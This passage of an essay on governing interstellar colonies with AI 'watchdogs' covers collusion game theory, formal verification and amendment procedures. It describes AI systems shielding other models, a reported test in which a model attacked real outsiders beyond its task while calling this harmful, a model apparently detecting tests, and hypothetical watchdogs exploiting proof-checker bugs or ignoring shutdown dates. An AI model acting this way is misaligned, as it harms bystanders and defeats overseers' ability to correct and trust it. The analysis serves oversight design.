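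D, the defender's advantage, depends on physics and technology, so nobody can choose it. Ćirković expects it to be orders of magnitude. If D is 100, removing one rogue would take more than 100 equally strong neighbours, but fewer than a dozen star systems lie within ten light-years of the Sun. The coalition would have to recruit colonies more than 20 light-years away. News would take over 20 years to reach the most distant of them, and their fleets would need more than 80 years to arrive, by which time the rogue might be far stronger.

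If the neighbours can't remove a rogue, they could try to contain it by shooting down the ships it sends out. A strong defensive advantage helps, since each neighbour need only protect its own system. But it does not stop ships bound for unsettled stars, where the rogue could found new colonies and grow. Containment would therefore work better in the middle of settled space than at the frontier, where new watchdogs are most common. It also would not help the colonists trapped in the rogue's own system.

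Stone considers a similar scheme, in which civilisations jointly contain any member that gathers too many resources, and worries that it has more points of failure than a single enforcer. Just a few civilisations could defeat the scheme if they decided the limit was foolish and pooled their resources. Watchdogs that all enforce the same code should be less likely to do this than independent civilisations, unless someone corrupts several of them.

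### Why watchdogs might protect one another

A sound or selfish watchdog might have reasons not to report a corrupt one, although we have assumed so far that it would. Two watchdogs of the same design might fear that exposing a flaw in one would lead people to retire both. Each might overlook the other's small violations in return for the same favour. A watchdog might even conceal another's fault in good faith, because it thinks a fight between them would be more dangerous than the fault. Researchers reported in 2026 that some AI models shield other models.

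Companies face the same difficulty with auditors. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) compared internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are honest but expensive. They found that the best arrangement may be to rely on internal auditors and send in external ones at random. They also found that the harshest penalties are not the best, because a heavier punishment leads to a larger bribe, as in Strulovici's chain of monitors. By the same logic, a faction that expects the watchdogs to destroy it will offer them anything it has.

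A colony could use a neighbour as its external auditor, but surprise inspections would be hard. An inspector's ship travelling at a quarter of light speed takes 40 years to cross ten light-years. Light from its departure takes only ten, so local watchdogs who see it leave have 30 years to prepare. Even if they first see the ship when it is one light-year away, they have three years. They could also refuse to let it land, and the more easily they can defend their system, the harder it would be for anyone to force an inspection.

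Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped the assumption that honest auditors exist. They showed how two corruptible supervisors could police each other. Suppose a factory owner gains 100 if both supervisors hide a violation, and so can pay each of them up to 50. If only one hides it, the other's report exposes the lie. The liar keeps the bribe of 50 but suffers a punishment worth 60, and the honest supervisor receives a reward of 60:

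| | Second supervisor reports it | Second supervisor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor reports it | 0 for each | 60 for the first, −10 for the second |
| First supervisor hides it | −10 for the first, 60 for the second | 50 for each |

Each supervisor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. If the other reports, a supervisor who also reports gets 0 instead of −10. If the other hides the violation, the one who reports gets 60 instead of 50. Both would prefer to hide it together, but neither can trust the other to do so. The principal needs only a reward larger than the bribe and a punishment at least as large as the bribe.

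The scheme is expensive because it needs two supervisors for every inspection, so Kofman and Lawarrée also studied a version in which the second supervisor comes later, and only sometimes. This version fails if the supervisors always know their positions, because collusion becomes possible again, and it also fails if they are never told. The solution is to tell the second supervisor its position some of the time, without letting the factory owner know when. Suppose the owner has paid the first supervisor 45 and has 55 left. A second supervisor who knows its position can earn 60 by exposing the first, which is more than the owner can offer.

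Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that the supervisors must not communicate and that repetition makes collusion more likely. Watchdogs in one colony would probably talk to each other and work together repeatedly. Suppose the factory owner offers the same bribes every year, and each watchdog hides the violation for as long as the other does. A watchdog that exposes the other earns 60 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps hiding the violation earns 50 every year. Collusion is worth more unless the watchdogs value next year's payoff at less than a sixth of this year's. A large enough reward would make exposure worth more, but once the reward exceeds the 100 that the owner stands to lose, the owner and a watchdog could profit by arranging for the watchdog to collect it.

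The model also requires someone to give the rewards and impose the punishments. In a colony with four watchdogs, the two that were not involved might do this, perhaps by changing how much energy each of the others receives. They would need evidence that nobody could forge, because a watchdog that is rewarded for exposing a corrupt colleague could also gain by framing an innocent one. Kofman and Lawarrée excluded framing from their model and noted that economists did not yet seem to have studied it.

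### A parent that certifies its offspring

A watchdog is easiest to check before it leaves. Its parent, the watchdog that installs it on the ship, can read its whole program, run it through any number of simulated crises, and cancel the launch if anything looks wrong. The new watchdog has no factories or weapons to resist with. A neighbouring watchdog ten light-years away has none of these advantages.

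But a certificate is only as reliable as the watchdog that issues it. A corrupt parent watchdog would approve corrupt offspring and reject sound ones. If it launched two ships, and every watchdog descended from it launched two more, it would have 2,046 corrupt descendants after ten generations, all with valid certificates.

The grandparent could check the parent's work without delaying the launch. Suppose three star systems lie in a line, ten light-years apart, with the grandparent in the first, the parent in the second and the new colony planned for the third. When the ship leaves, the parent transmits a copy of the new watchdog to the grandparent, which receives it ten years later. The grandparent inspects the copy and sends its verdict directly to the third system, which takes another 20 years. The ship takes 40 years, so the verdict arrives first. The new watchdog could stay locked until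 it receives approval.

A corrupt parent could defeat this by sending the grandparent a sound program and loading a different one onto the ship, or by leaving out the lock. Like the Byzantine traitor, it would be telling different things to different colleagues, and only somebody at the shipyard could catch it. A colony with four watchdogs would have three other inspectors there. Each of the four could put its own successor on the ship and examine the other three, so a single corrupt parent could send only one corrupt watchdog.

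A stored copy of the original watchdog could serve as another examiner, like the stored judges that Finnveden and colleagues proposed to guard against drift. Every ship could carry one, and it would be unaffected by anything that had corrupted the parent since the first launch.

But the original would be the least capable watchdog in the line. Neyman wants the watchdog on Earth to build more powerful versions of itself so that it can safely allow other AIs to become more powerful too. If colony watchdogs did the same, each would have to judge successors more capable than itself, and the original would have to judge a machine many generations ahead of it. Keeping all watchdogs at the same level would make them easier to certify but might let the colonists' own AIs overtake them. A certificate would be more useful if a much weaker examiner could verify it without trusting its issuer.

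## Narrow mandates and mathematical proof

A weak examiner can check a mathematical proof. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying 83 by 97, no matter who found them. Similarly, a superintelligence could write a proof that its successor will never exceed its mandate, and a simple program could check each step.

Such a proof would end the regress of oversight, because a watchdog that cannot exceed its task does not need another to guard it. Forethought's whole proposal depends on this. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build "provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits", and would probably oppose the watchdogs if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the universal code. Surveillance that catches terrorists can also find dissidents, so Forethought would not trust any present government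 with such a system.

### Guards that see, remember or do less

A watchdog is less likely to exceed its mandate if it lacks the means to do so. Forethought points to structured transparency, which lets an inspector learn the answer to a permitted question and nothing else. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler check a bag for explosives without learning what else is inside.

Cryptographers can do the same with data. Suppose three shipyards hold 20, 30 and 70 units of fuel, and the watchdog may learn only the total. Each yard splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, ignoring thousands, and sends one part to each of three computers:

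| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard A | 512 | 873 | 635 | 20 |
| Yard B | 407 | 218 | 405 | 30 |
| Yard C | 930 | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| Sum, ignoring thousands | 849 | 155 | 116 | 120 |

Each computer publishes only the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums give the true total of 120, but even two of the computers together cannot work out how much fuel any one yard has.

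A yard can still lie about its fuel, so somebody has to measure it. The watchdog might also combine permitted answers. If it may ask for the total of yards A and B as well as the total of all three, it can subtract 50 from 120 and learn that yard C has 70. And a watchdog that is the strongest power in the system could seize all three computers, so the method protects the colonists only if something else prevents this.

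In another design, an AI inspector enters a factory, sees everything, and has its memory erased once it has reported "safe" or "unsafe". Each report carries one bit, so an inspector that tried to smuggle out a million-bit blueprint through its answers would need at least a million inspections. But erasing the memory also hides patterns that span several factories. If a forbidden machine needs 100 tonnes of some material and ten factories hold 10 tonnes each, ten inspectors may all find nothing wrong. The colonists would also need to be sure that the memory had been erased.

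*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of a monitor with no weapons. The distributed system would look for projects such as vacuum-decay experiments, instantly delete everything irrelevant, and alert others when it found something. Stone, who quotes the suggestion, thinks it would be practical with highly sophisticated technology and expects it could expose a project long before construction began.

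A corrupt monitor of this kind could miss a danger or raise a false alarm, but it could not conquer the colony. However, someone still has to answer the alarm. A fleet from ten light-years away would arrive decades late, and the colonists are no help if their own government is building the weapon. If a powerful local force answers, the colony has to guard against that force instead. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose the monitor watches a million factories and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them each year. If a real project appears once a century, the responders will face 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

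Aviel Parrack proposes giving all the hard power in a colony to "servant angels" that would be transparent and tightly constrained. Some might be narrow programs instead of minds. Everyone else would have great wealth and freedom, mostly in virtual worlds, but no weapons that could threaten the angels. The angels would escort settlers to a new star, help build the first factories, and check that new worlds complied with the code. Anyone who wanted to join them would have to become equally transparent. Parrack would have people build this system gradually and give it more power only as the assurances about it improved. That is wiser than trusting a new machine with everything at once, although people can't gradually send an enforcer too far away to recall.

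Programs on an ordinary computer have low privileges because the operating system blocks their forbidden requests. Parrack's angels would need a similar layer beneath them that they could not alter and that was simple enough for people to be sure of.

### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Testers can only try inputs one at a time, and a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

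Consider a lock on a drone's weapon that must never open without codes from both the planner and the checker. Call a state "safe" if the lock is closed or both codes are present. The engineers prove two things:

1. The lock is in a safe state when the drone is switched on.
2. From any safe state, every step that the program can take leads to another safe state.

The lock is then safe after any number of steps. A small yearly chance of failure adds up over 100 million colonies and a billion years, whereas one proof covers every copy of the program for as long as its assumptions hold. The proof or its assumptions may still be wrong, but adding colonies does not make that more likely.

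The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and devices). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day per line of code.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler correctly translated the code into machine instructions. Its developers later extended the proof to the machine instructions on some processors. A kernel like this could stop an AI from opening a file it has no right to read, but not from misusing a file it is entitled to open.

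### The case for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, who had considered a watchdog for Earth in 2022, wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They proposed extending this kind of guarantee from programs to an AI's effects on the world. It would need three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
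2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Where certainty is impossible, the proof could establish a limit on risk, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. One advantage is that people might not need to understand the AI, because it could attach a proof to each plan it proposed, and a simple gate could block any plan without a valid proof.

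Critics of the framework mostly accept its logic but doubt that anyone can build its parts. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body. The amount of labour also looked impossible, since verifying ten million lines of code at seL4's rate would take about 23,000 person-years.

AI has since removed most of the objection about labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make verification much cheaper, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write and they can then try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith (2026), in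 *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs ran to 180 million lines, or 900 times the length of seL4's.

Machines have also proved some of the most famous results in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17.4 million lines long, followed in November 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) says that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Even so, Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, is more confident in it than in any other proof. The colonists would be in much the same position with a proof written by a superintelligence, able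 to check it without understanding why it works.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to this kind of confidence. They have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it in their own work, which nobody can do with millions of unreadable lines. The objection is fair for mathematics, where people want to understand, but weaker for a watchdog, since colonists mainly need to know that the theorem is true. They still need to trust the checker, though, and checkers have had bugs.

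In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's checker had failed to inspect one part of an expression. A week-old version of a separate checker did inspect that part but accepted the proof too, because of an unrelated bug. An honest author would be very unlikely to hit both bugs by accident, but a superintelligent watchdog that wanted to certify a corrupt successor would search for such a pair.

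Lean's developers responded with better checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency and can check Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Its makers also used AI to translate it into another programming language, so that a fault in one compiler would probably not affect both versions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what users must still take on trust. The consistency proof relies on Lean's official checker and assumes that set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians would accept. Some assumption always remains, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

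### Defining the forbidden harms

Once machines can write proofs, deciding what to prove is the harder task. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Writing this in Lean with the usual symbol for whole numbers produces a false statement, because that symbol includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

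If the statement to be proved were false, nobody could prove it, so the engineers would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the right one. If the definition of suffering left out digital minds, for example, the engineers would get their proof, every checker would correctly accept it, and the watchdog would ignore the torture of a trillion digital people.

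Mismatches are already common. When OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, according to Xena, about 38 of the files did not state the paper's main theorem. The company had not claimed that they did, but a careless reader could easily have assumed so. The Riemann proof is more convincing partly because mathematicians had written and reviewed Lean's definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Other statements are much harder to check. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Mathematicians at least agree on what that conjecture means, but there is no comparable agreement about what suffering means.

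Engineers could check one formal definition against another, but they would then have to check the second. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls this the "grounding regress" and argues that it can end only when a person judges, unaided, that a formal object means a particular informal thing. This resembles the regress of oversight but is less alarming, because a definition has no goals and people can spend centuries examining it before any ship leaves.

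In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a faithful translation of ordinary mathematical writing into Lean requires resolving its ambiguities, and that this is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in general. Their result rules out a method that works for every text. A patient group of people could still translate one short list of prohibitions, but the result suggests that they should not leave the job to an AI and assume the translation is right.

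A rule about the watchdog's own equipment, such as "no weapon fires without two codes", is much easier to write than a rule like "nobody causes astronomical suffering", which covers everything that might happen in a star system. Proof is therefore better suited to preventing some active failures than to preventing silent ones.

### From the program to the star system

Any proof about the physical world depends on a model of it. Anthropic's proofs cover 239 specified ways of feeding data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, but not that they give the right answers. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and rely on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

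A model of a whole star system would have far more gaps, including some in the physics. If a watchdog's model included Stone's assumption that triggering vacuum decay takes at least the energy of a star, the watchdog could prove that every small laboratory is safe. The proof would be valid, but a small experiment could still destroy the universe if Binder's low-energy Higgs route is feasible. A 1% chance that the model is wrong on this point leaves a risk of up to 1%, however good the proof is, and every watchdog with the same model shares that risk.

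Banning every experiment that the watchdog cannot prove safe would rule out much of physics, because people run experiments mainly to learn things that their models do not yet contain.

The colonists must also be sure that the watchdog's computers run the verified program. A chip could report a fingerprint of the program it is running. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that a different program matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But a faction that made the chips could build them to report the right fingerprint while running a different program.

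Inspectors could cut open a sample of chips to look for tampering. If 1% of the chips are bad, opening 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in a batch of 10,000 is bad, opening 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it, and that one chip may be enough to do serious harm if it controls the weapons. Comparing the results of chips from several makers would help, just as voting helps against copying errors.

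Real hardware can also break a proof's assumptions even if its makers haven't tampered with it. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row can flip bits in the row beside it, including bits it has no permission to change. And a watchdog that expands its own factories will keep adding machines, and the guarantee would have to cover all of them.

### Proofs about systems that learn

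Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training. Researchers can prove modest facts about small networks, for example that a slight change to a picture will not change the label a network gives it. Nobody knows which patterns of numbers would correspond to "stays within its mandate". Verified software and reliable chips would guarantee only that the network runs exactly as its makers trained it, even if that training gave it bad goals.

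Questioning the AI about its mandate is no substitute. The UK AI Security Institute found this when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack a software project belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real outsider. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it attacked just as often, and with 16 additions to its notes it attacked in every trial.

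An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. The instruction appeared in a summary of the model's earlier work rather than where people normally put rules, so the three failures may overstate the danger. But six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it detected signs of a test.

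The model's reasoning is also worrying for anyone hoping to rely on a written mandate. Mythos 5 often argued on poor grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. A watchdog might similarly answer every question about its mandate correctly, then persuade itself during a difficult operation that the rules did not apply. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, hard tasks, though they did not test this explanation.

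Dalrymple's gate examines only the plans, so it doesn't require any proof about the network. But it still needs a definition of harm and a model of the world, and a plan may consist mostly of words. For example, a watchdog could propose giving the colonists advice, and no one could use an existing model of human psychology to prove what they would do after hearing it.

### Whether a narrow mandate can stay narrow

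Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an AI with a purview "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace". Its duties nevertheless include preventing underhanded negotiation. Neyman's example is the United States threatening to draw offensive pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. To enforce this rule, the AI would have to monitor private diplomacy and decide which threats were unfair. Neyman responds to worries about the AI's influence by saying that it would not decide how to divide up the universe. That is true, but it would influence the negotiations in which others decide this.

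Designers could leave out a duty like that, but they would have to include self-protection, since a watchdog that anyone can disable protects nobody. Every watchdog must therefore look out for rivals and for attempts to disable it. Almost anything could contribute to such an attempt, including a chip factory, a course in rocket engineering or a political party that opposes surveillance.

Staying ahead could also take up much of the colony's economy. If strength depended only on industry, a watchdog that had to be ten times as strong as all the colonists together would need about 91% of the colony's industry. For every factory the colonists added, it would have to add ten or forbid theirs. If it stayed ahead by improving itself instead, as Neyman suggests, each new version would need a new proof, and a machine that the people who wrote the original mandate had never examined would be responsible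 for it.

A mandate could list the threats that a watchdog may resist, such as physical attacks on its computers, hidden factories above a certain size and unlicensed superintelligences. This list might be precise enough to prove things about, but colonists with a capable AI of their own would look for a method that was not on it. A broader mandate, such as "resist anything that threatens your ability to enforce the code", would leave no gaps, but it would also allow the watchdog to ban the rocket course.

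A better compromise may be to let the watchdog look for a wide range of threats but limit what it can do about them. Neyman's AI would destroy an invader's weapons without injuring people. A colony's watchdog might have permission to disable machines but no means to imprison or censor anyone. These limits concern its own equipment, so engineers would have a better chance of proving that it obeys them. However, a faction could protect a forbidden machine by crowding people around it.

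Another difficulty is that the political party may want to remove the watchdog lawfully. Neyman's exception for procedures agreed in advance would protect the party as long as it followed those procedures and the watchdog recognised that it had.

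## Who may amend, overrule or switch off a watchdog

Removing a watchdog lawfully requires somebody with the authority to order it, and whoever has that authority becomes a kind of guard too. Suppose a council on Earth can add prohibitions to the universal code. The council has no weapons, but every watchdog will enforce its decisions, so it commands more force than any single watchdog. A faction that captured the council could ban its rivals' factories in every colony at once.

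According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build human-level AI would have to choose the document that sets out the AI's goals, and the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final decision. Unless the founders of the watchdog scheme decide otherwise, a board on Earth could end up with final authority over colonies that do not exist yet.

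### Too easy or too hard to change

Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update could block moral and social progress. It also warns that rogue actors will find a way around the wording of a code that is too narrow, or rewrite one that is too easy to update.

Suppose that nine key-holders decide on amendments, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. A corrupt key-holder signs any bad amendment and refuses any good one:

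| Signatures needed | Chance that a bad amendment can pass | Chance that corrupt key-holders block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 61% |

A hijack can last longer than a delay to a good amendment, which is a reason to require more than five signatures. If new key-holders take over every century, the supporters of a blocked amendment can try again, whereas a hijacker's first amendment can abolish the amendment procedure. Over 1,000 centuries, the chance of a hijack is about 59% with five signatures and 0.3% with seven. Even if every key-holder had to sign, a good amendment would need only two or three attempts on average in this model.

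The model assumes that honest key-holders always agree, which makes requiring unanimity look better than it is. If each honest key-holder had an even chance of sincerely opposing a given amendment, it would take about 1,300 attempts to get all nine signatures, and an early mistake would last some 130,000 years. A warning about a new way to destroy the universe could not wait even one century. For such emergencies, the founders could let a few key-holders impose a ban that lapses unless the others confirm it, and forbid them to impose the same ban again.

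*Liberalism Forever*, by Goldstein and Salib, argues for locking in as little as possible at the start, because markets and democracies have done well by correcting errors and finding solutions that nobody could have predicted. Marx foresaw real dangers in industrialisation but not the welfare state, and nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that a coal miner's job would give way to an ultrasound technician's. For space, Goldstein and Salib picture many levels of federation, with weaker requirements at the wider levels. Under that arrangement, the universal code would be the shortest law, and colonists could change most of their laws without asking anyone to amend a watchdog.

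Another way to limit early mistakes is to settle space in stages. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, floats the idea of handing out a tenth of the resources at the start, another tenth after a hundred years, a third after a thousand, and so on. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* points out that people could repair a fault between rounds but could not correct a grant of everything at once. Likewise, if engineers found a flaw in the watchdogs' code after 500 years, only the colonies founded on the first 20% of resources would have it, and the next ships could leave with a better version.

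### Who votes and who interprets

Forethought imagines everyone voting on new prohibitions but leaves open who counts as everyone. For possible answers it refers to "Mitigating downside risks", a section of the *AI 2040* supplement, which it says covers both market and democratic ways to decide which acts are harmful enough to prevent. The supplement also acknowledges that even an advanced superintelligence might need to reflect for a long time before it could define torture and slavery precisely. The first ships may therefore leave with provisional definitions that somebody will have to revise.

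Voting gets harder when voters can copy themselves. In an electorate of 10 billion, a faction of one million that doubled its numbers every year would have a majority after 14 years. Goldstein and Salib warn that the easy reproduction of AI voters could break the system. The discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* includes a suggested remedy, which is to treat all copies of a person as one entity. This works on the day of copying. But after a thousand years apart, two copies may agree about nothing, and making them share a vote would be unfair to both.

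A market has a different weakness, which is that a few people can end up buying control. The same post compares tradable claims to galaxies with the vouchers that ordinary Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The post therefore proposes banning people from selling their share of space. Influence over the universal code would probably end up in a few hands too if people could sell it, so a ban on selling votes would need to be at least as strict.

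Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would require a consensus of the world's major powers to amend or retire the watchdog on Earth. Neyman doesn't want the rule to name the United States and China, because they may not matter in a hundred years, and credits Rose Hadshar with the analogy of an old treaty, still in force, that gave great power to the Vatican. A formula would avoid this problem, for example by giving a veto to every power with at least 10% of the world's industry. But a power that could not persuade its rival would have a reason to shrink the rival's industry below 10%. And if an early mistake in the code favoured one power, that power would veto the correction.

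After a vote, watchdogs could count the ballots themselves instead of relying on a returning officer to declare the result. At five kilobytes each, 10 billion signed ballots take up 50 terabytes, which Earth could transmit to every colony. The watchdogs would still have to rely on whoever compiled the register of voters.

Somebody also has to interpret the amendment. If the voters ban "large" particle accelerators, the interpreters in each colony will decide what counts as large, and can loosen or tighten the law without another vote. Voters could limit this discretion by setting an exact energy limit, but a faction could then build a machine just below it.

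### Proving that a message is genuine

In ancient Judaea, a court declared the start of each month and announced it with beacon fires. According to the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, opponents lit misleading fires, so the court had to send messengers instead. A watchdog that receives amendments by radio also needs a way to tell genuine amendments from false ones.

The usual method today is a digital signature. The authority signs each message with a private key, and every watchdog carries the matching public key. The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so a watchdog can pass it to its offspring without enabling anyone to forge messages. But signatures are safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one, and nobody has proved that this is hard.

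On 5 December 2026, in their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", the two companies announced that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. But they also said they were bringing forward their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

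On Earth, engineers who learn of a weakness can replace the system, but a colony 100 light-years away would hear about it a century late. The two companies made their discoveries separately, so a colony's own AIs might find the same weakness before the warning arrived. A faction that found it first could forge an order telling the watchdog to accept only the faction's key, and the watchdog would then reject the real warning as a forgery. The newer standards could fail in the same way, since a watchdog would depend on them for far longer than anyone has tried to break them. Requiring several signatures based on unrelated mathematical problems would help, unless one discovery broke them all.

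Secrets shared before departure do not have this weakness. Suppose that Earth and the watchdog both know two secret numbers, a = 17 and b = 42. Earth attaches to message number m a tag equal to

am + b, with multiples of 101 removed.

For message 5, the tag is 127 − 101 = 26. A forger who sees the message and its tag can narrow the secret down to 101 possible pairs of numbers, but each pair gives a different tag for message 6, so a guess has one chance in 101 of being right, however intelligent the forger is. With a prime number near 3 × 10³⁸ in place of 101, the chance is negligible, and no advance in mathematics or computing can improve it. A longer message needs a slightly more complicated formula.

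Earth must use each pair only once. With the same pair, the tag for message 6 would be 43, and a forger who saw both tags could subtract 26 from 43 to find that a is 17. A full-sized pair is 32 bytes, so a billion years of pairs, at one message a year, would fit into 32 gigabytes. Earth would need a separate set for each colony, or 3.2 billion gigabytes for 100 million colonies. Earth could easily store that much, but keeping it all secret would be harder.

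The drawback is that anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a thief who copied the secrets at either end could forge amendments. The problem is worse when colony A founds colony B, because A's watchdog has to supply B's secrets, and a corrupt one could keep a copy and impersonate Earth forever. Earth could send fresh secrets by ship, but that would take decades and the crew might copy them. A sensible watchdog would probably demand both a signature and a tag, so that a forger would have to make a mathematical discovery and also steal the secrets.

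A faction might find it easier to block an amendment than to forge one. To make blocking noticeable, Earth could send a signed message every year, even if nothing had changed. The watchdog would then need a rule for what to do if the messages stopped. If it shut down, anyone with a jammer could disarm it. Carrying on as before is safer against most threats, but it would let a faction that benefited from a mistake in the code preserve the mistake by jamming the correction.

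Signatures and tags cannot show that the sender should still be obeyed. If a dictator takes over the council and its keys, the dictator's amendments will pass every check. Splitting the keys among people on different planets would make this harder, but it would also slow amendments.

### While colonies hold different versions

Suppose that in year 0 Earth announces that it now permits a type of accelerator that the code used to ban. Colony A, ten light-years away, hears in year 10 and builds one. Colony B is 90 light-years from Earth and 80 from A, so its watchdog enforces the old code until the news arrives in year 90. Light from A's accelerator can't reach B before then, so B's watchdog should have no reason to conclude that A's watchdog has gone bad and prepare for war.

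This cannot happen if Earth broadcasts to both colonies directly. Light from the accelerator leaves A no earlier than year 10 and reaches B no earlier than year 90, when Earth's message also arrives. The direct path from Earth to a watchdog is never longer than a path through another colony, so the watchdog always receives an amendment at least as soon as it can see anyone acting on it. But if the message to B is lost or delayed at a relay station, B may well mistake lawful conduct for a crime. Each message should contain the whole code, because a watchdog that missed amendment 8 could not otherwise make sense of amendment 9.

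Conflicts are harder to avoid if two places can amend the code. If councils 100 light-years apart adopt contradictory amendments in the same year, watchdogs near each council will enforce the local version for up to a century before the other version reaches them. A rule that the older council's amendment prevails would eventually bring all the watchdogs into agreement, but by then people would have built laboratories and bought land under the other amendment.

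Stone considers making one location the cultural and normative anchor for every settled system. It would send each system's AIs briefings on newly discovered dangers and updates on moral theories. A single centre would give all amendments a clear order, but Stone admits that it would also be a dangerous single point of failure. Neyman's consensus would be harder to capture, because a faction would have to win over every major power, but it would be slow across interstellar distances. If some powers were 100 light-years from the centre, a proposal would take a century to reach them, their votes would take another to return, and the most distant colonies would learn the result after 300 years. Forethought's phrase "legitimate authorities" fits either arrangement.

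Forethought notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually stop messages from reaching distant settlements. After that, no central authority can amend a settlement's code, so it becomes permanent, mistakes included, unless it names a local authority to inherit the power to amend it.

### Ending a watchdog's rule

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill recommends that any major new institution be explicitly temporary, with a clause requiring people to reauthorise it after a fixed period. The paper's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members founded it under interim agreements and began negotiating definitive ones five years later. The definitive agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the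 United States to join.

A fixed renewal date would also reassure people who feared being stuck with the founders' mistakes. But if the watchdog shuts down when nobody renews it, anyone who wants to trigger vacuum decay only has to block agreement until the date passes. Colonies could also miss the deadline by mistake. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, about 100,000 of 100 million colonies would lose their watchdogs at the first renewal. If the old terms instead continue until people agree on new ones, the colony stays protected, but whoever benefits from the old terms can stall the talks forever. As a compromise, the watchdog's optional powers, such as collecting taxes, could lapse automatically while its power to stop far-reaching catastrophes continued.

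Intelsat could not have prevented its members from replacing it, but a watchdog could ignore its expiry date. A timer built into its hardware would not help much if the watchdog could build a successor without one.

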